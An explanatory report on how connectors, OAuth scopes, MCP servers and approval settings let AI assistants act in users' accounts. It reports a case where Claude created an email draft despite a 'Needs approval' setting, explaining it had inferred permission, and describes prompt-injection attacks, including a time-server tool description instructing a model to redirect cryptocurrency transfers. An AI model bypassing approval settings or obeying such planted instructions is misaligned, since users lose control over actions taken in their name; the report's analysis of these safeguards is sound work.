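# AI assistants that people connect to their own accounts through connectors and automation platforms

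## What people connect to AI assistants, and what standing authority means

An AI assistant is a chat product that runs on a large language model, a program that produces text in reply to text. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are the best-known examples. Since 2023 the makers of assistants have let users link them to outside services. People with no technical training now connect an assistant to their mail, calendar, files and sometimes a payment card, mostly by signing in and clicking through a consent screen. An assistant together with the connections, settings and instructions its user has attached to it can be called a composition, and usually nobody has reviewed the composition as a whole.

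Connections matter because a language model by itself can only write. *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), OpenAI's announcement of the first such links, noted that a model's text may contain useful instructions, but another process has to follow them. Most people had to follow them themselves. In *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, Granados (2026) describes how the model suggests a list of steps and "you become its hands", opening the calendar, finding the document and sending the email. A connected assistant can do those steps itself, so it becomes important to know which ones it can do without asking.

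### Tools, connectors and triggers

A tool is one operation that an assistant can call in another service. Privacy International's *Risks in turning AI chatbots into AI agents... and using MCP* uses the example of a calendar with tools such as "retrieve events", "create event" and "edit event". Each tool has a name, a written description and a list of the inputs it needs. The assistant fetches the list of tools from the service, and when a user types a request, the model, rather than the user, picks a tool and fills in the inputs. For example, if a user writes that a Saturday wedding has moved to Sunday, the model works out which tool to call and what date to enter. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the current technical specification for this exchange, calls this arrangement "model-controlled".

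*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, divides tools into perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change something outside the assistant, for instance by editing a file or sending an email. A mail account typically offers both reading and acting, so "I connected my email" can mean that the assistant may only read messages or that it may also send them.

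A connector links an assistant to an outside account. It gives the assistant a set of tools and normally relies on a stored credential to access the account. Product names vary and keep changing. Anthropic calls the link a "connector", while OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* calls it an "app" and uses "plugin" for a package that can contain one or more apps along with reusable instructions.

Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets an assistant discover and call tools from outside programs, called MCP servers. The MCP website compares the standard to a USB-C port, which lets many devices use the same shape of plug. In *AI Agents and Memory*, the policy institute New America expects that most users will never hear of MCP. That seems right, since a person who connects a calendar sees a sign-in page and a list of permissions.

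People also connect assistants to their accounts through automation platforms such as Zapier, Make and n8n, which let a user join apps into a workflow with little or no code. For example, when a customer fills in an order form, a workflow might add a row to a spreadsheet and send a confirmation. The event that starts a workflow is called its trigger, and the workflow then runs without anyone asking for it at that moment. In older workflows, the user fixed every step in advance. An assistant placed inside a workflow makes judgements while it runs, so it may take an action the user didn't expect.

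### From fixed rules to always-on agents

Automation platforms were well established before chat assistants arrived. When OpenAI announced plug-ins for ChatGPT on 23 March 2023, Zapier was one of twelve outside companies with one ready. Marketing AI Institute's *ChatGPT Just Got Eyes, Ears, and Internet Access* singled out Zapier because it already connected to thousands of other tools. *New ChatGPT Plugins Link Present-Day Internet and Third-Party Apps* (2023) reported that this one plug-in let users reach Gmail and Google Sheets from a chat.

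OpenAI said plug-ins would take "safe" and "constrained" actions in response to a user's "explicit request". Its testers had already found that plug-ins released without safeguards could send fraudulent and spam emails, or carry out prompt injection, in which a model wrongly treats text from a web page, file or message as an instruction.

Each service still needed its own custom link. On 25 November 2024, Anthropic released MCP, which *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (Anthropic, 2024) presented as one protocol to replace many separate integrations. According to *The risks in the protocol connecting AI to the digital world* (Olvera, 2025), it was originally meant to let Claude's desktop app reach local files and simple tools. Programmers quickly took it much further. Stein found an unofficial Google Calendar server on the code-sharing site GitHub dated 5 December 2024, ten days after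 the launch. Anthropic built a calendar tool into Claude in April 2025, and OpenAI built one into ChatGPT that August, so people could get the same ability without installing a server four to eight months after hobbyists had it.

TechRadar's *I’m loving the new Gmail and Calendar access in ChatGPT Plus* said that giving ordinary paying ChatGPT users access to Gmail and Google Calendar was overdue, since Google's own assistant, Gemini, already had both. Olvera's experience that September shows roughly how well such connections worked. Claude went through hundreds of her emails and built a spreadsheet of recent Nobel Prize winners, with some errors. When she asked it to schedule a dinner with colleagues, it got the start time wrong twice. By then, Claude could also connect to Stripe, a payment processor. Models have improved a great deal since, and more connections are available. Anthropic's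 *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) counted over 950 MCP servers in Claude's directory.

In 2026 assistants began to work without waiting for a message. On 29 September OpenAI launched "dots", always-on personal agents that keep working on a goal between conversations. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* placed them among a growing number of such products. The same day, ChatGPT gained automations that start when something changes in a connected app, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Such triggers had until then been a feature of automation platforms rather than chat products. Dots reached subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan worldwide on 2 December. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices a price drop on a television its owner bought weeks ago, checks the shop's price-match policy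 and starts a refund request "once you approve". Unlike the plug-ins of 2023, which acted when a user explicitly asked, this agent finds the task itself and involves the person only to approve it.

### A florist connects four accounts

A hypothetical florist runs a small shop in the United States and pays for ChatGPT Plus. ChatGPT offers every connection she makes in this example.

In the first week she connects Gmail, because wedding enquiries keep getting lost among supplier newsletters. In the second she adds Google Calendar, so that the assistant can check a delivery date before it suggests a reply. She then connects Google Drive, where she keeps the spreadsheet of orders; this connection includes actions on Google Sheets. When she runs out of ribbon on a Friday afternoon in the fourth week, she saves a card in ChatGPT Wallet, which lets a dot pay at an online checkout. OpenAI first offered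 Wallet to US subscribers on its expensive Pro plan, and *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reported that it was later extended to Plus users in the US.

Each of these steps solves a small nuisance and takes a few minutes. After a month, the florist has a system that reads her customers' emails, reschedules deliveries, edits her order sheet and shops for supplies, though she never sat down to design one. Each new connection can also widen the effects of earlier ones. After week one, a customer's email asking for Friday instead of Thursday could lead to a polite reply at most. After week three, the same email can lead the assistant to change a calendar entry and a row in the order sheet. Whether it makes those changes without her involvement depends on settings she may have seen once, while doing something else.

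### Three conditions for standing authority

The florist's assistant has standing authority over an action when it can take that action, now and in future, without a person approving it. An action here means a change to something outside the conversation, such as a sent email, a moved appointment or a payment. Three conditions have to hold together:

1. a valid credential covers the action;
2. a tool for the action is switched on;
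3. no approval gate lies before the action.

An approval gate is a point at which an action waits until a person allows or refuses it.

An assistant has standing authority only if it has a credential, a tool, and permission to act without asking each time. If the florist disconnects her Gmail account, the assistant still has a tool for sending mail but no account to send it from. If her Google sign-in permits deleting a whole calendar but the connector has no tool for that, the assistant can't delete it. If the credential and tool are both in place but she has chosen "Always ask", the assistant needs her approval before each change.

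OpenAI's settings control the third condition separately from the other two. Changing an app permission affects only when ChatGPT asks before using access it already has. A florist who sets everything to "Always ask" therefore ends her assistant's standing authority, but the assistant keeps its access to her mail until she disconnects the account.

Stein makes a related distinction between an agent's action space, which its tools determine, and its autonomy, which depends on how someone has configured it. Standing authority needs both, so it cannot be measured from a list of connected tools alone, because the list does not show whether the assistant must ask before using them. The protocol's specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, but it does not require this ("SHOULD" marks a recommendation in technical standards), and it leaves the design of the interaction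 to each product. One assistant could therefore ask before calling a tool while another calls the same tool on the same server without asking.

Standing authority also applies to particular actions, so the florist's assistant can have it for some actions and not others. Before a dot pays with her saved card through Wallet, she sees the merchant, the items, the total and the card, and then authorises that one purchase with her face or fingerprint. This fourth connection sounds like the most dangerous of the month, but it gives the assistant no standing authority to spend. OpenAI similarly says that for plug-ins that trade financial assets, a saved app permission is "not standing permission to trade". A user who has never opened the settings normally has the default, "Allow low-risk actions", under which ChatGPT itself approves any action it classes as low risk. The florist's more ordinary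 connections may therefore give the assistant more standing authority than her saved card does.

### Reading, and running unattended

Standing access is a lasting permission to reach data in an account. ChatGPT's "Allow read actions" setting gives the assistant only standing access, so it reads without asking but asks before it makes changes. Standing access has privacy risks, some of them serious, but an assistant that can only read an order sheet cannot corrupt it.

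Whether a run is unattended depends on who starts it. The florist can set up a task that starts whenever a new Gmail message arrives and pauses for her review if it reaches an action that needs approval. That run is unattended, but the assistant has no standing authority over the action. The assistant can also have standing authority in a run she starts herself. If she has turned off all approval prompts for her calendar and types a request at the counter, the assistant will change an appointment without showing her the change first. When an unattended run also has standing authority, a stranger's email can trigger a change in her business while she is asleep.

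### Four test cases

The definition should give clear answers on ordinary uses of email.

| What the assistant does | Credential and tool | Approval gate | Standing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves a draft reply, which the florist sends herself | For drafts only | None before the draft | None over sending |
| Sends a mail after she clicks "Allow once" | For sending | Yes | None |
| Sends a mail under "Always allow" | For sending | None | Yes, over sending |
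| Shows her a nightly summary of orders | For reading only | None | None; it has standing access |

Saving a draft changes her mailbox, so strictly speaking the assistant has standing authority to save drafts. This matters little, because no customer sees a draft and she can delete it. But anyone counting assistants with standing authority has to specify which actions qualify, or an assistant that only saves drafts will count the same as one that sends invoices.

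Her click approves only that one email. She may barely have read it, and careless clicking is a real weakness of this arrangement, but the action still required a person's approval.

"Always allow" looks nearly the same on the screen as a one-time approval, but OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that it permits supported future actions without repeated prompts. The florist sees and approves the first email, and that click also authorizes the two-hundredth. OpenAI withholds the button from members of managed workspaces and for actions that need additional safety review. Sending an email may need such review, so she may not get the choice for every message. ChatGPT can also refuse a sensitive action despite a saved approval, but this is not an approval gate because no person makes the decision. Standing authority means that the assistant can act without her, though some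 of its attempts may still fail.

The nightly summary changes nothing, although it feels like the most autonomous of the four because it runs on a schedule while the shop is closed. If she asks for the summary by email, the assistant needs a tool for sending mail. If that tool doesn't require her approval for each message, the assistant has standing authority to send mail, and it can email her customers too unless something limits the recipients to her own address.

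Many people are in the florist's position, which raises two questions. The first is how many of the assistants that non-specialists have connected to their own accounts have standing authority, meaning they can change something that matters without asking, and how many only read or wait for approval. The second is who designed an assistant with that authority. The florist picked the accounts, OpenAI chose the default setting, and Google decided which permissions its sign-in page would offer, but none of them looked at the whole setup.

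## How connecting an account gives an assistant access

The florist connected Gmail in about a minute. This supplied two of the three conditions for standing authority: a credential that covers certain actions and a set of tools for carrying them out. She made one visible decision, on a consent screen. Google, OpenAI and the connector's developers had already made most of the other decisions.

### From the Connect button to the first call

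The florist opens the list of apps in ChatGPT, selects Gmail and clicks "Connect". Her browser opens a Google page, where she signs in, sees what access ChatGPT is requesting and approves it. This exchange uses OAuth, which lets one service use another on a person's behalf without receiving that person's password.

In OAuth, each permission on that screen is called a scope. The florist reads a short description of each scope, but she grants a list of operations set by the service that holds the data. In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) counted 17 scopes in Google Calendar covering 37 operations, 24 of which are permitted by more than one scope. A developer whose connector only needs to look up appointments can therefore request a narrow scope or a broad one, and makes that choice before the florist sees the screen.

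Once she approves, Google issues a token, a stored credential that accompanies later requests and that she never sees. Anthropic describes how tokens work for the connector that links Claude to Microsoft 365, Microsoft's package of mail, calendar, files and Teams chat. An access token opens the account but typically expires after 60 to 90 minutes. Anthropic's servers can then use a refresh token to get a new one without asking the user. By default, the refresh token expires only after 90 days without use, so an assistant that checks the mail every morning never reaches that limit.

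Some security checks also happen only when an employee connects the account. If a firm requires staff to use a company-managed laptop, Microsoft records which device the employee used to connect. In Anthropic's tests, later requests carried that record regardless of which device the employee was using.

Next, the assistant fetches the list of tools from the MCP server, and nothing on the screen changes. The model may pick more than one tool for a single request. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues explain in *AgentBound* (2026) that the result of each call goes back to the model, which can then request another. Even a simple question such as "which weddings are this week?" may therefore set off several calls.

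Each call reaches the service under the user's own identity, so Claude can open only the Microsoft files and messages the user can already open. This restricts what Claude can reach in a firm where staff have different access, but matters less for an owner who can open everything. Emails that Claude sends through the connector carry a hidden label identifying them as an agent's work, but calendar changes, file changes and Teams messages currently do not.

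The service cannot judge whether a call fits the user's request. *Beyond OAuth* (2026), a research proposal for narrower permissions, explains that all actions within a token's scope look the same to the service. If the florist's token covers sending mail, the service treats a reply to one bride and a message to every customer as equally valid.

### Permissions wider than the task

A user connecting Google apps to ChatGPT can choose which apps to connect, but she must accept every permission for each one, even though Google's consent screen has separate boxes. OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* explains that if she leaves something out, a message says that ChatGPT needs all the requested permissions, and she should try again and choose "Select all".

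Zhu and colleagues compared the permissions that connectors in ChatGPT and Claude request at sign-in with the narrowest permissions their tools could work with. Six connectors requested broader permissions than their tools needed.

| Connector | Operations the requested permissions allowed | Operations the narrowest sufficient permissions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
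| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude, Google Drive | 45 | 27 |
| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 |

In late 2025, ChatGPT's Gmail connection had permission to modify and delete messages, although its interface only offered reading. Claude's Gmail and Calendar connectors requested only the permissions they needed, so Google was not forcing developers to request more. ChatGPT can now act in some of these apps, so it may now use some of the permissions that it didn't need then.

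Claude's Microsoft 365 connector requests permission to send mail, change calendars and delete files along with its other permissions, but it uses those three only if an organisation has switched on the tools that need them. An administrator can switch on these tools months later, when staff have forgotten the consent screen, which is one reason to care about unused permissions. Anthropic kept the tools off by default for organisations that already used the connector when the tools were introduced.

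An assistant's tools can also change without anyone changing a setting. In November 2026 Google released its own MCP servers for Gmail, Drive, Calendar and five other services. Google's *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control* (2026) says that assistants which look up tools as they run get improvements automatically, and presents this as an advantage. It usually is, but it also means that a new tool can become available under an old scope without a new consent screen. When an assistant needs more scopes, the current version of MCP advises it to keep the ones it requested earlier, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, so permissions tend to accumulate.

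A connection also works outside the conversation in which the user set it up. In ChatGPT, it belongs to the account, and both ordinary chats and long research tasks can use it. In a managed workspace, an administrator can set up a connection that other people use without signing in to the outside service themselves. If several agents use one token, the outside service identifies them all as the same user, which makes it harder to work out afterwards which agent did what.

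Access lasts until somebody ends it or the connection goes unused for long enough. Disconnecting an account stops future access through it, but OpenAI notes that existing conversations, saved files and saved memories remain. For example, a summary of a customer's email can remain in a conversation after the assistant has lost permission to read the email.

### Fastmail's three levels and Google's tool list

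The email provider Fastmail divides the same ground differently. A user who connects an assistant to its MCP server chooses among three levels of access, in any combination:

- reading and searching mail, contacts and calendars;
- drafting replies, moving, deleting and organising mail, and updating contacts and calendars;
- sending email.

A florist on Fastmail could allow the first two and leave out the third. Her assistant would then have no credential for sending, so it couldn't send a message through that connection, whatever its approval settings and even if she clicked carelessly or a misleading email told it to. The levels are coarse, though. Drafting and deleting come together, so an assistant that prepares replies can also delete an emailed order. Fastmail's settings list each connected assistant with its access, the date the user first granted it, and the time and location of the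 latest use. The user can remove the assistant there without opening it.

Google sets a similar limit through the tools its new servers offer. In *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers*, Smith (2026) found that the public Gmail server can search, read and label mail and create drafts, but can't send, reply or forward. The Drive server can create a file but can't share or delete one. Google reserves its tools for sending mail for partners. Anthropic appears to be one, because its Google connector advertises sending, replying and forwarding. A small developer's assistant may therefore have the same scopes as Claude but only be able to create drafts.

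From 1 February 2027, Google's terms will require AI agents to use these servers. Older software connections will still work for agents, but slowly and in breach of the terms. Programs without AI can keep using them as before. Google says its servers include user confirmations, activity logs and controls for administrators, so the rule should bring more assistants under the same safeguards. However, the rule relies on developers to declare honestly whether their software uses AI, and the terms forbid them to disguise an agent. The definition of an agent is broad and probably covers a home-made script that passes an inbox to a language model, but Smith found that Google had not addressed hobby use directly.

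The new terms also require developers to delete Google Workspace data when a user disconnects. It isn't obvious how that applies to an old chat that quotes an email.

Fastmail relies on the user to control the limit, which she can see in her settings. Google's limit protects even users who never think about it, but Google can lift it by adding a tool or admitting a partner.

### Keys, local programs and signed-in browsers

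People who use automation platforms or follow online tutorials often come across connection methods that skip the consent screen. The simplest is an API key, a long string of characters that a service accepts in place of a sign-in. The user creates the key in one service and pastes it into another. Fastmail offers such a key as an alternative to OAuth. The user has to set any limits on the key's access when creating it, and anyone who obtains a copy can use it.

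An MCP server can also be a program on the user's own computer, as in the protocol's original use. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional and says most local servers should skip the OAuth procedure and take credentials from their "environment", meaning settings stored on the computer. The credentials are often API keys.

A local server usually runs with the user's own system privileges. If the florist installs one to look up addresses on a map, it may also be able to open her tax returns, because the operating system treats it like any other program she starts. Bühler and colleagues examined 296 of the most popular MCP servers and estimated that 83% need outgoing network access, 80% read environment settings and 74% read files. Many have good reasons for this, but a program that can read every file and contact any website can also copy private documents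 elsewhere, and no consent screen lists those abilities.

The last route is a signed-in browser, which an assistant can operate to use a website much as the user does, even if the website offers no connector. The password manager 1Password has built a service that handles logins for Meta's Muse and other personal agents. When the agent reaches a login page, it requests a saved login. If the user approves, 1Password fills in the password and removes it before the agent carries on. The agent never sees the password and can't reach the rest of the vault.

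This protects the password far better than pasting it into a chat, but it doesn't limit what the agent can do once signed in. 1Password acknowledges that the agent may be able to read information and take actions within the account. A browser session has no scopes, so approving the login can let the agent do everything the website lets the owner do. For an online shop, that may include changing the delivery address and ordering with a stored card.

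### Who checks a connector, and who lets staff connect it

Connectors go through only limited checks, though people may assume that somebody has vetted any connector in a product's list. Microsoft has verified Anthropic as a publisher, which confirms who is behind the Microsoft 365 connector but not whether a particular shop should give Claude its mail. Google has a verification process and security assessments for apps that use OAuth, and says that its hosted servers make both easier to complete. Each of these checks covers one app at a time, so none of them covers what the florist's Gmail connector can do once her order sheet and calendar are attached to the same assistant.

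Connectors outside the lists may not be reviewed at all. A user connects Claude to Fastmail by choosing "Add custom connector" and pasting a web address, and the same steps would work for an address that a stranger had recommended. A server run by someone honest may also be out of date. Dhamsania (2026) warns in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that older servers may not have kept up with the protocol's stricter rules.

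Whether staff need permission depends on the account. A person with an ordinary Gmail address has no administrator, so she can approve the connection herself. In Microsoft 365 for business, a Global Administrator, the person with full control of the firm's Microsoft accounts, must approve Claude's connector once before anyone can use it. After that, any employee can connect, even from a free Claude account, unless the administrator has limited the connector to certain people. In a shop with four staff, the owner is probably the administrator, and she may approve the connector for her own use without realising that she has also made it available to the other three.

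An employee may also connect a work mailbox to a Claude account that the firm doesn't control. Anthropic offers a setting to prevent this, called "Restrict verified-domain connectors to your enterprise", but somebody has to know about it and turn it on. In ChatGPT's managed workspaces, an administrator may have to enable an app before staff can connect it. These controls help firms that have someone to manage them, but many small businesses don't.

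### Computing the smallest permission

MiniScope, the system that produced the connector comparison above, is designed so that neither the developer nor the model chooses the scopes. The assistant starts with no permissions. When the user makes a request, the model submits a plan of its calls, and a solver finds the smallest set of scopes that covers them.

The solver first ranks the scopes, treating scope B as broader than scope A if B allows everything A allows. It then counts the operations each scope allows and finds the set of scopes that covers every planned call with the lowest total count. Suppose a task needs two calls. One scope covers both and allows 30 operations, while two narrower scopes cover one call each and allow 5 and 8 operations. The solver picks the two narrower scopes because their total is only 13. MiniScope then asks the user to approve any selected scope she hasn't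 already granted. It also holds the real credential and checks each call before passing it on.

Zhu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a reply to an email. Reading the email requires only read access, but it contains an instruction to delete it after replying, and the model adds the deletion to its plan. MiniScope then has to request permission to delete, which gives the user a chance to refuse an action she never asked for.

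The researchers tested the system on made-up requests for ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. The system added 1–6% to the time a task took. When they asked language models to choose the scopes instead, commercial models of 2025 found the best answer 70–83% of the time and open models 20–34%. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, reported confirmation rates ranged from 18% to 60%, depending on the simulated user's habits, though a user who always chose "Always allow" stopped seeing prompts after the first few requests. Because the users were simulated, the test can't show whether real people would read the prompts or make good choices.

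Some tasks have no single smallest set of permissions. In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) built tasks from the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish. For about 30–33% of the Microsoft tasks and 3.2% of the Google tasks, there were at least two sufficient sets of permissions, neither of which contained the other. One set might reach more services while the other could change more data. For editing a message in a Teams channel, one such set allowed 6 operations and another 265. The first would be smaller by MiniScope's count, but a count gives reading a calendar the same weight as deleting a mailbox. Because the tasks came from the tables, the percentages don't show how often real users would meet this problem.

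Xu also gave six newer models a list of sufficient permissions and told them to choose the one that granted the least. They avoided needlessly large grants in 99% of 1,708 decisions, which suggests that models have become much better at this, although choosing from a list is easier than composing a request. But in 22% of decisions, another option was at least as safe as the model's choice on every measure of risk and safer on one. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the permission. That makes sense for a company with a security team, but the florist would hardly know how to choose between two lists of Microsoft permissions.

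Even perfectly chosen scopes don't limit the details of an action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that limits should also cover details such as who receives a message, how much is paid and how much data returns to the model. MiniScope doesn't limit these details. Once the florist lets her assistant send mail, the assistant can send the wrong message to the wrong customer without exceeding its scope. *Beyond OAuth* tries to tie permission to the particular task, and in its benchmark its system allowed every legitimate task and blocked every attack. Deriving the right limits from an ordinary sentence remains difficult because the sentence may be ambiguous.

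### Manifests for MCP servers

AgentBound restricts the local programs that OAuth doesn't cover, using a system modeled on Android app permissions. Each MCP server comes with a manifest, a short file that lists the kinds of access the server needs, such as reading files or using the network. The user then approves a particular folder or web address, and the server runs inside a container, a sealed-off part of the computer that blocks all other access. The florist's map server could contact the map company's website but couldn't read her tax returns.

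Almost no existing server has a manifest, so Bühler and colleagues had language models write one from each server's code. They report 80.9% accuracy, but that figure rests on very few developers' replies. The team sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers, and 74% didn't answer. Judging by the percentages, 17 accepted the manifest and 4 rejected it. In a more informative check, two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers. The automatic version matched theirs exactly for 28 servers and differed by one item for another 14.

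In tests with malicious servers, the container stopped nine attacks, including one in which a map server secretly redirected requests to an attacker's address. The protection added up to about 0.4 seconds when a server started and less than a thousandth of a second to each operation after that.

The container could not stop attacks that stayed within the declared permissions. One server was offered only as a way to tell the time, but its description contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made with a different tool. The time server never touched a forbidden file or website, so the container had nothing to block. Connected accounts have the same weakness, because a mail server must be able to contact the mail provider, and a manifest that allows the connection does not distinguish between fetching a message and deleting it.

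## How approval settings decide when an assistant must ask first

An assistant's credentials and tools determine what it can do in an account, but the product determines whether it must wait for a person's approval first. The Model Context Protocol only recommends that a person be able to refuse a tool call, and a mail server that receives a valid request can't check whether anyone clicked "Allow". Each company therefore makes its own rules, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both changed theirs within a few months.

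Approval rules apply after the model picks a tool and before the call goes out. The product looks up the user's setting for that tool or account and may also run an automated check on the action. It then makes the call, shows the user an approval card, or refuses.

### ChatGPT's four options

OpenAI lists four options for apps connected to ChatGPT, though not every app or account offers all of them:

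- "Always ask": ChatGPT asks before reading anything and before changing anything.
- "Allow read actions": ChatGPT reads without asking but asks before changes.
- "Allow low-risk actions": ChatGPT approves low-risk actions itself, and may ask about riskier ones or refuse them.
- "Allow all actions": ChatGPT carries out supported actions without asking.

Under the default setting, "Allow low-risk actions", OpenAI says that actions such as sending an email, creating or editing a file, changing sharing settings and buying something may need more review. Those examples cover most of what the florist's assistant does for her, so the default may hold back more actions than its name suggests. But OpenAI says only "may", so she can't tell in advance which edits to her order sheet ChatGPT will make without asking.

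The account-wide menu doesn't include "Allow all actions", so a user has to open the settings of an individual app or connected account to choose it. It is easier to loosen a permission from an approval card in the middle of a task. One button on some cards, also labelled "Allow low-risk actions", approves the current action and any later low-risk actions on the same account. A florist who had chosen "Always ask" could undo that choice this way while trying to reschedule one delivery.

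### What changed in June 2026

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026: ChatGPT's ordinary chat, its agent mode, Claude, Claude Cowork (Anthropic's agent for longer office tasks) and Codex (OpenAI's coding agent). For the two chatbots, they connected a Gmail account made for the experiment and asked the assistant to draft and send an email. They repeated the tasks under each available setting in a fresh session, then revoked the permission and checked whether the revocation had taken effect.

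ChatGPT's chat required approval for every action that a permission covered. The researchers found no way to turn off the prompts or approve actions in advance. This seems to contradict the options OpenAI now lists.

The dates explain most of the difference. On 8 June, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026), administrators of managed workspaces gained a choice of "Always ask", "Any changes" and "Important actions". The default, "Important actions", let ChatGPT read from apps without asking. OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog* (2026) records that personal accounts got similar choices in June, but doesn't give the day. Michael and Roesner therefore probably tested ChatGPT just before the change, or before it reached their account. Their finding was very likely correct at the time and out of date within weeks.

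In an undated post on OpenAI's community forum, *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a ChatGPT user described having to approve the same kind of change every time they updated records in Notion, an online workspace for notes and databases. The user asked for a way to allow updates only to selected databases, or only for the next 30 minutes. OpenAI's current options include lasting permissions for an account, but neither of those narrower limits.

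The labels have also changed since June. OpenAI's *Kawalan pentadbir, keselamatan dan pematuhan untuk pemalam dan aplikasi*, the Malay edition of its guide for administrators, still uses the earlier names, including "Never ask" for the loosest option. The earlier label "Important actions" described what ChatGPT would ask about, whereas "Allow low-risk actions" describes what it will do without asking, which is arguably more useful for users to know.

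### Claude's "Needs approval"

In mid-2026 Claude had three settings for each tool: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Michael and Roesner set the tool for creating email drafts to "Needs approval", but Claude created a draft without asking them. The browser's console, a technical log of what a web page is doing, showed that Claude's call had the label "approvalRequired: false". When they asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt.

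The log entry is good evidence, unlike a model's explanation of its own behaviour, which is weak. The researchers reproduced the result at least three times in June and July, and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. They concluded that a language model was sometimes reviewing actions in the user's place, and that users could not switch this off without losing the tool.

The incident was mild. Claude is not reported to have sent any email this way, and a draft does little harm. But if asking for a draft counted as approving it, as one could argue, the setting would have no effect on any action the user requests. Someone who chose it to see each change first would not get to see the ones she requested before they were made.

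Anthropic has since made automatic review an official part of the product. It began merging Cowork with ordinary Claude chats on 16 September 2026, according to its release notes (Anthropic, 2026). In the merged version, the message box has a mode that applies on top of each tool's setting. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* explains how the mode and the tool settings combine, including a fourth tool setting, "Always ask", that is still rolling out. A third mode, "Skip", is in Cowork's own menu.

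| Tool setting | Manual mode | Auto mode | Skip mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Always allow" | Runs | Runs without a check, unless the connector marks the tool as destructive | Runs |
| "Needs approval" | Asks | Runs unless an automated check flags the action | Runs |
| "Always ask" | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| "Blocked" | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

Auto is becoming the default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, while Enterprise plans mostly start in Manual. A self-employed person on Pro therefore gets a looser default than a large company with its own security staff. People who last chose Manual keep that setting.

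In Auto mode, "Needs approval" usually means approval by software. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* explains that, in the browser version, a separate check compares a consequential action with what the user originally asked for and blocks it if the two don't match. This could well catch things that a person clicking through a dozen approval cards would miss, but it isn't an approval gate, because no person decides. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions, and suggests closer supervision or Manual mode for tasks involving money, important files or messages sent in the user's name.

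The "Always allow" setting removes both the user's approval and most of the automated check. The rest of the check applies only if the connector marks a tool as destructive. Anthropic's example is a tool that deletes data. A tool that sends email may not be marked because it deletes nothing, even though a sent email can't be taken back.

A user who wants a tool to wait for her approval in every mode now has to set it to "Always ask". The setting covers only that tool, and Claude may be able to get the same information with a different one. If she later taps "Always allow" for the tool on her phone, that replaces "Always ask". Anthropic says that Claude "is built to ask" under this setting, which describes the design but doesn't guarantee that Claude will ask.

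Anthropic's own descriptions of individual connectors can now mislead users. Tom's Guide's *Claude can now send Gmail emails* recommends having Claude ask before every email. It also quotes an Anthropic support page that says Claude asks by default before it shares, moves or trashes a file in Google Drive. Those tools are probably set to "Needs approval", in which case Claude would ask in Manual mode but could share a file without asking in Auto mode.

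On Team and Enterprise plans, an owner can set limits for all members, who can't override them. Anthropic gives the example of letting Claude search and summarise email but not send it. For a shop with four staff, this may be the most useful control, provided the owner knows about it.

### Three settings for "send mail"

Suppose the florist asks ChatGPT to tell a customer that her peonies will arrive a day late.

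With Gmail set to "Always ask", ChatGPT shows a card with the proposed email and waits for the user's approval before sending it. It also asks before looking up the customer's earlier messages.

Under "Allow low-risk actions", she will probably still see an approval card before the email goes out, since sending is one of OpenAI's examples of an action that may need review. But ChatGPT decides whether to show the card. If it classed a short note to a regular customer as low risk, it would send the note without asking her. Her assistant might therefore have standing authority to send the email, depending on a classification she doesn't control.

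If a user's Gmail connection offers "Allow all actions" and the user selects it, ChatGPT has standing authority to send emails without showing an approval card before each one.

Claude can have standing authority to send email, meaning it doesn't have to ask each time, even when the user has set the sending tool to "Needs approval". If a shop owner on Claude Pro chose that setting and left the mode on Auto, Claude could send an email once the automated check let it through. In Manual mode, the same setting would make Claude wait for her approval, and it would have standing authority only if she chose "Always allow". Anyone counting the assistants that can send mail without asking would therefore have to record both the mode and the tool's setting.

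"Always allow" also covers different things in different products. The French developer Mistral AI offers the choice separately for each function of a connector, according to its *Safety and approvals*, so a user can allow one kind of update and keep approving the rest. Claude lets users apply it to a single tool or a whole group. According to *Use Grok Bot*, xAI's guide to its assistant, clicking the button saves a rule under which "similar actions run on their own". That wording doesn't specify how similar an action has to be, but the rule appears in a list that the user can edit.

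### Browsers and payments

An approval setting on a connector has no effect when an assistant reaches the same account another way. For example, ChatGPT's agent mode lets the model control a remote browser. Michael and Roesner found no way to set permissions for this browser, and ChatGPT freely did things in it that would have needed permission elsewhere, such as opening Gmail. During their tests, ChatGPT therefore had to ask before every covered action on a mailbox in chat, but could use the same mailbox in agent mode without asking.

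OpenAI advises people who use agent mode to enable only the apps a task needs and to avoid open-ended requests like "Check my email and handle everything." This advice is sensible, but it uses the wording of a request as a permission setting, and busy people are likely to make open-ended requests.

Some of Anthropic's limits on Claude's browser version apply in every mode. The *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* requires explicit permission before Claude grants an authorisation, changes a permission setting or enters potentially sensitive information on a website. The guide forbids making purchases, creating accounts and permanently deleting anything altogether. Anthropic's announcement of the newer side panel, however, lists purchases among the actions Claude asks about first.

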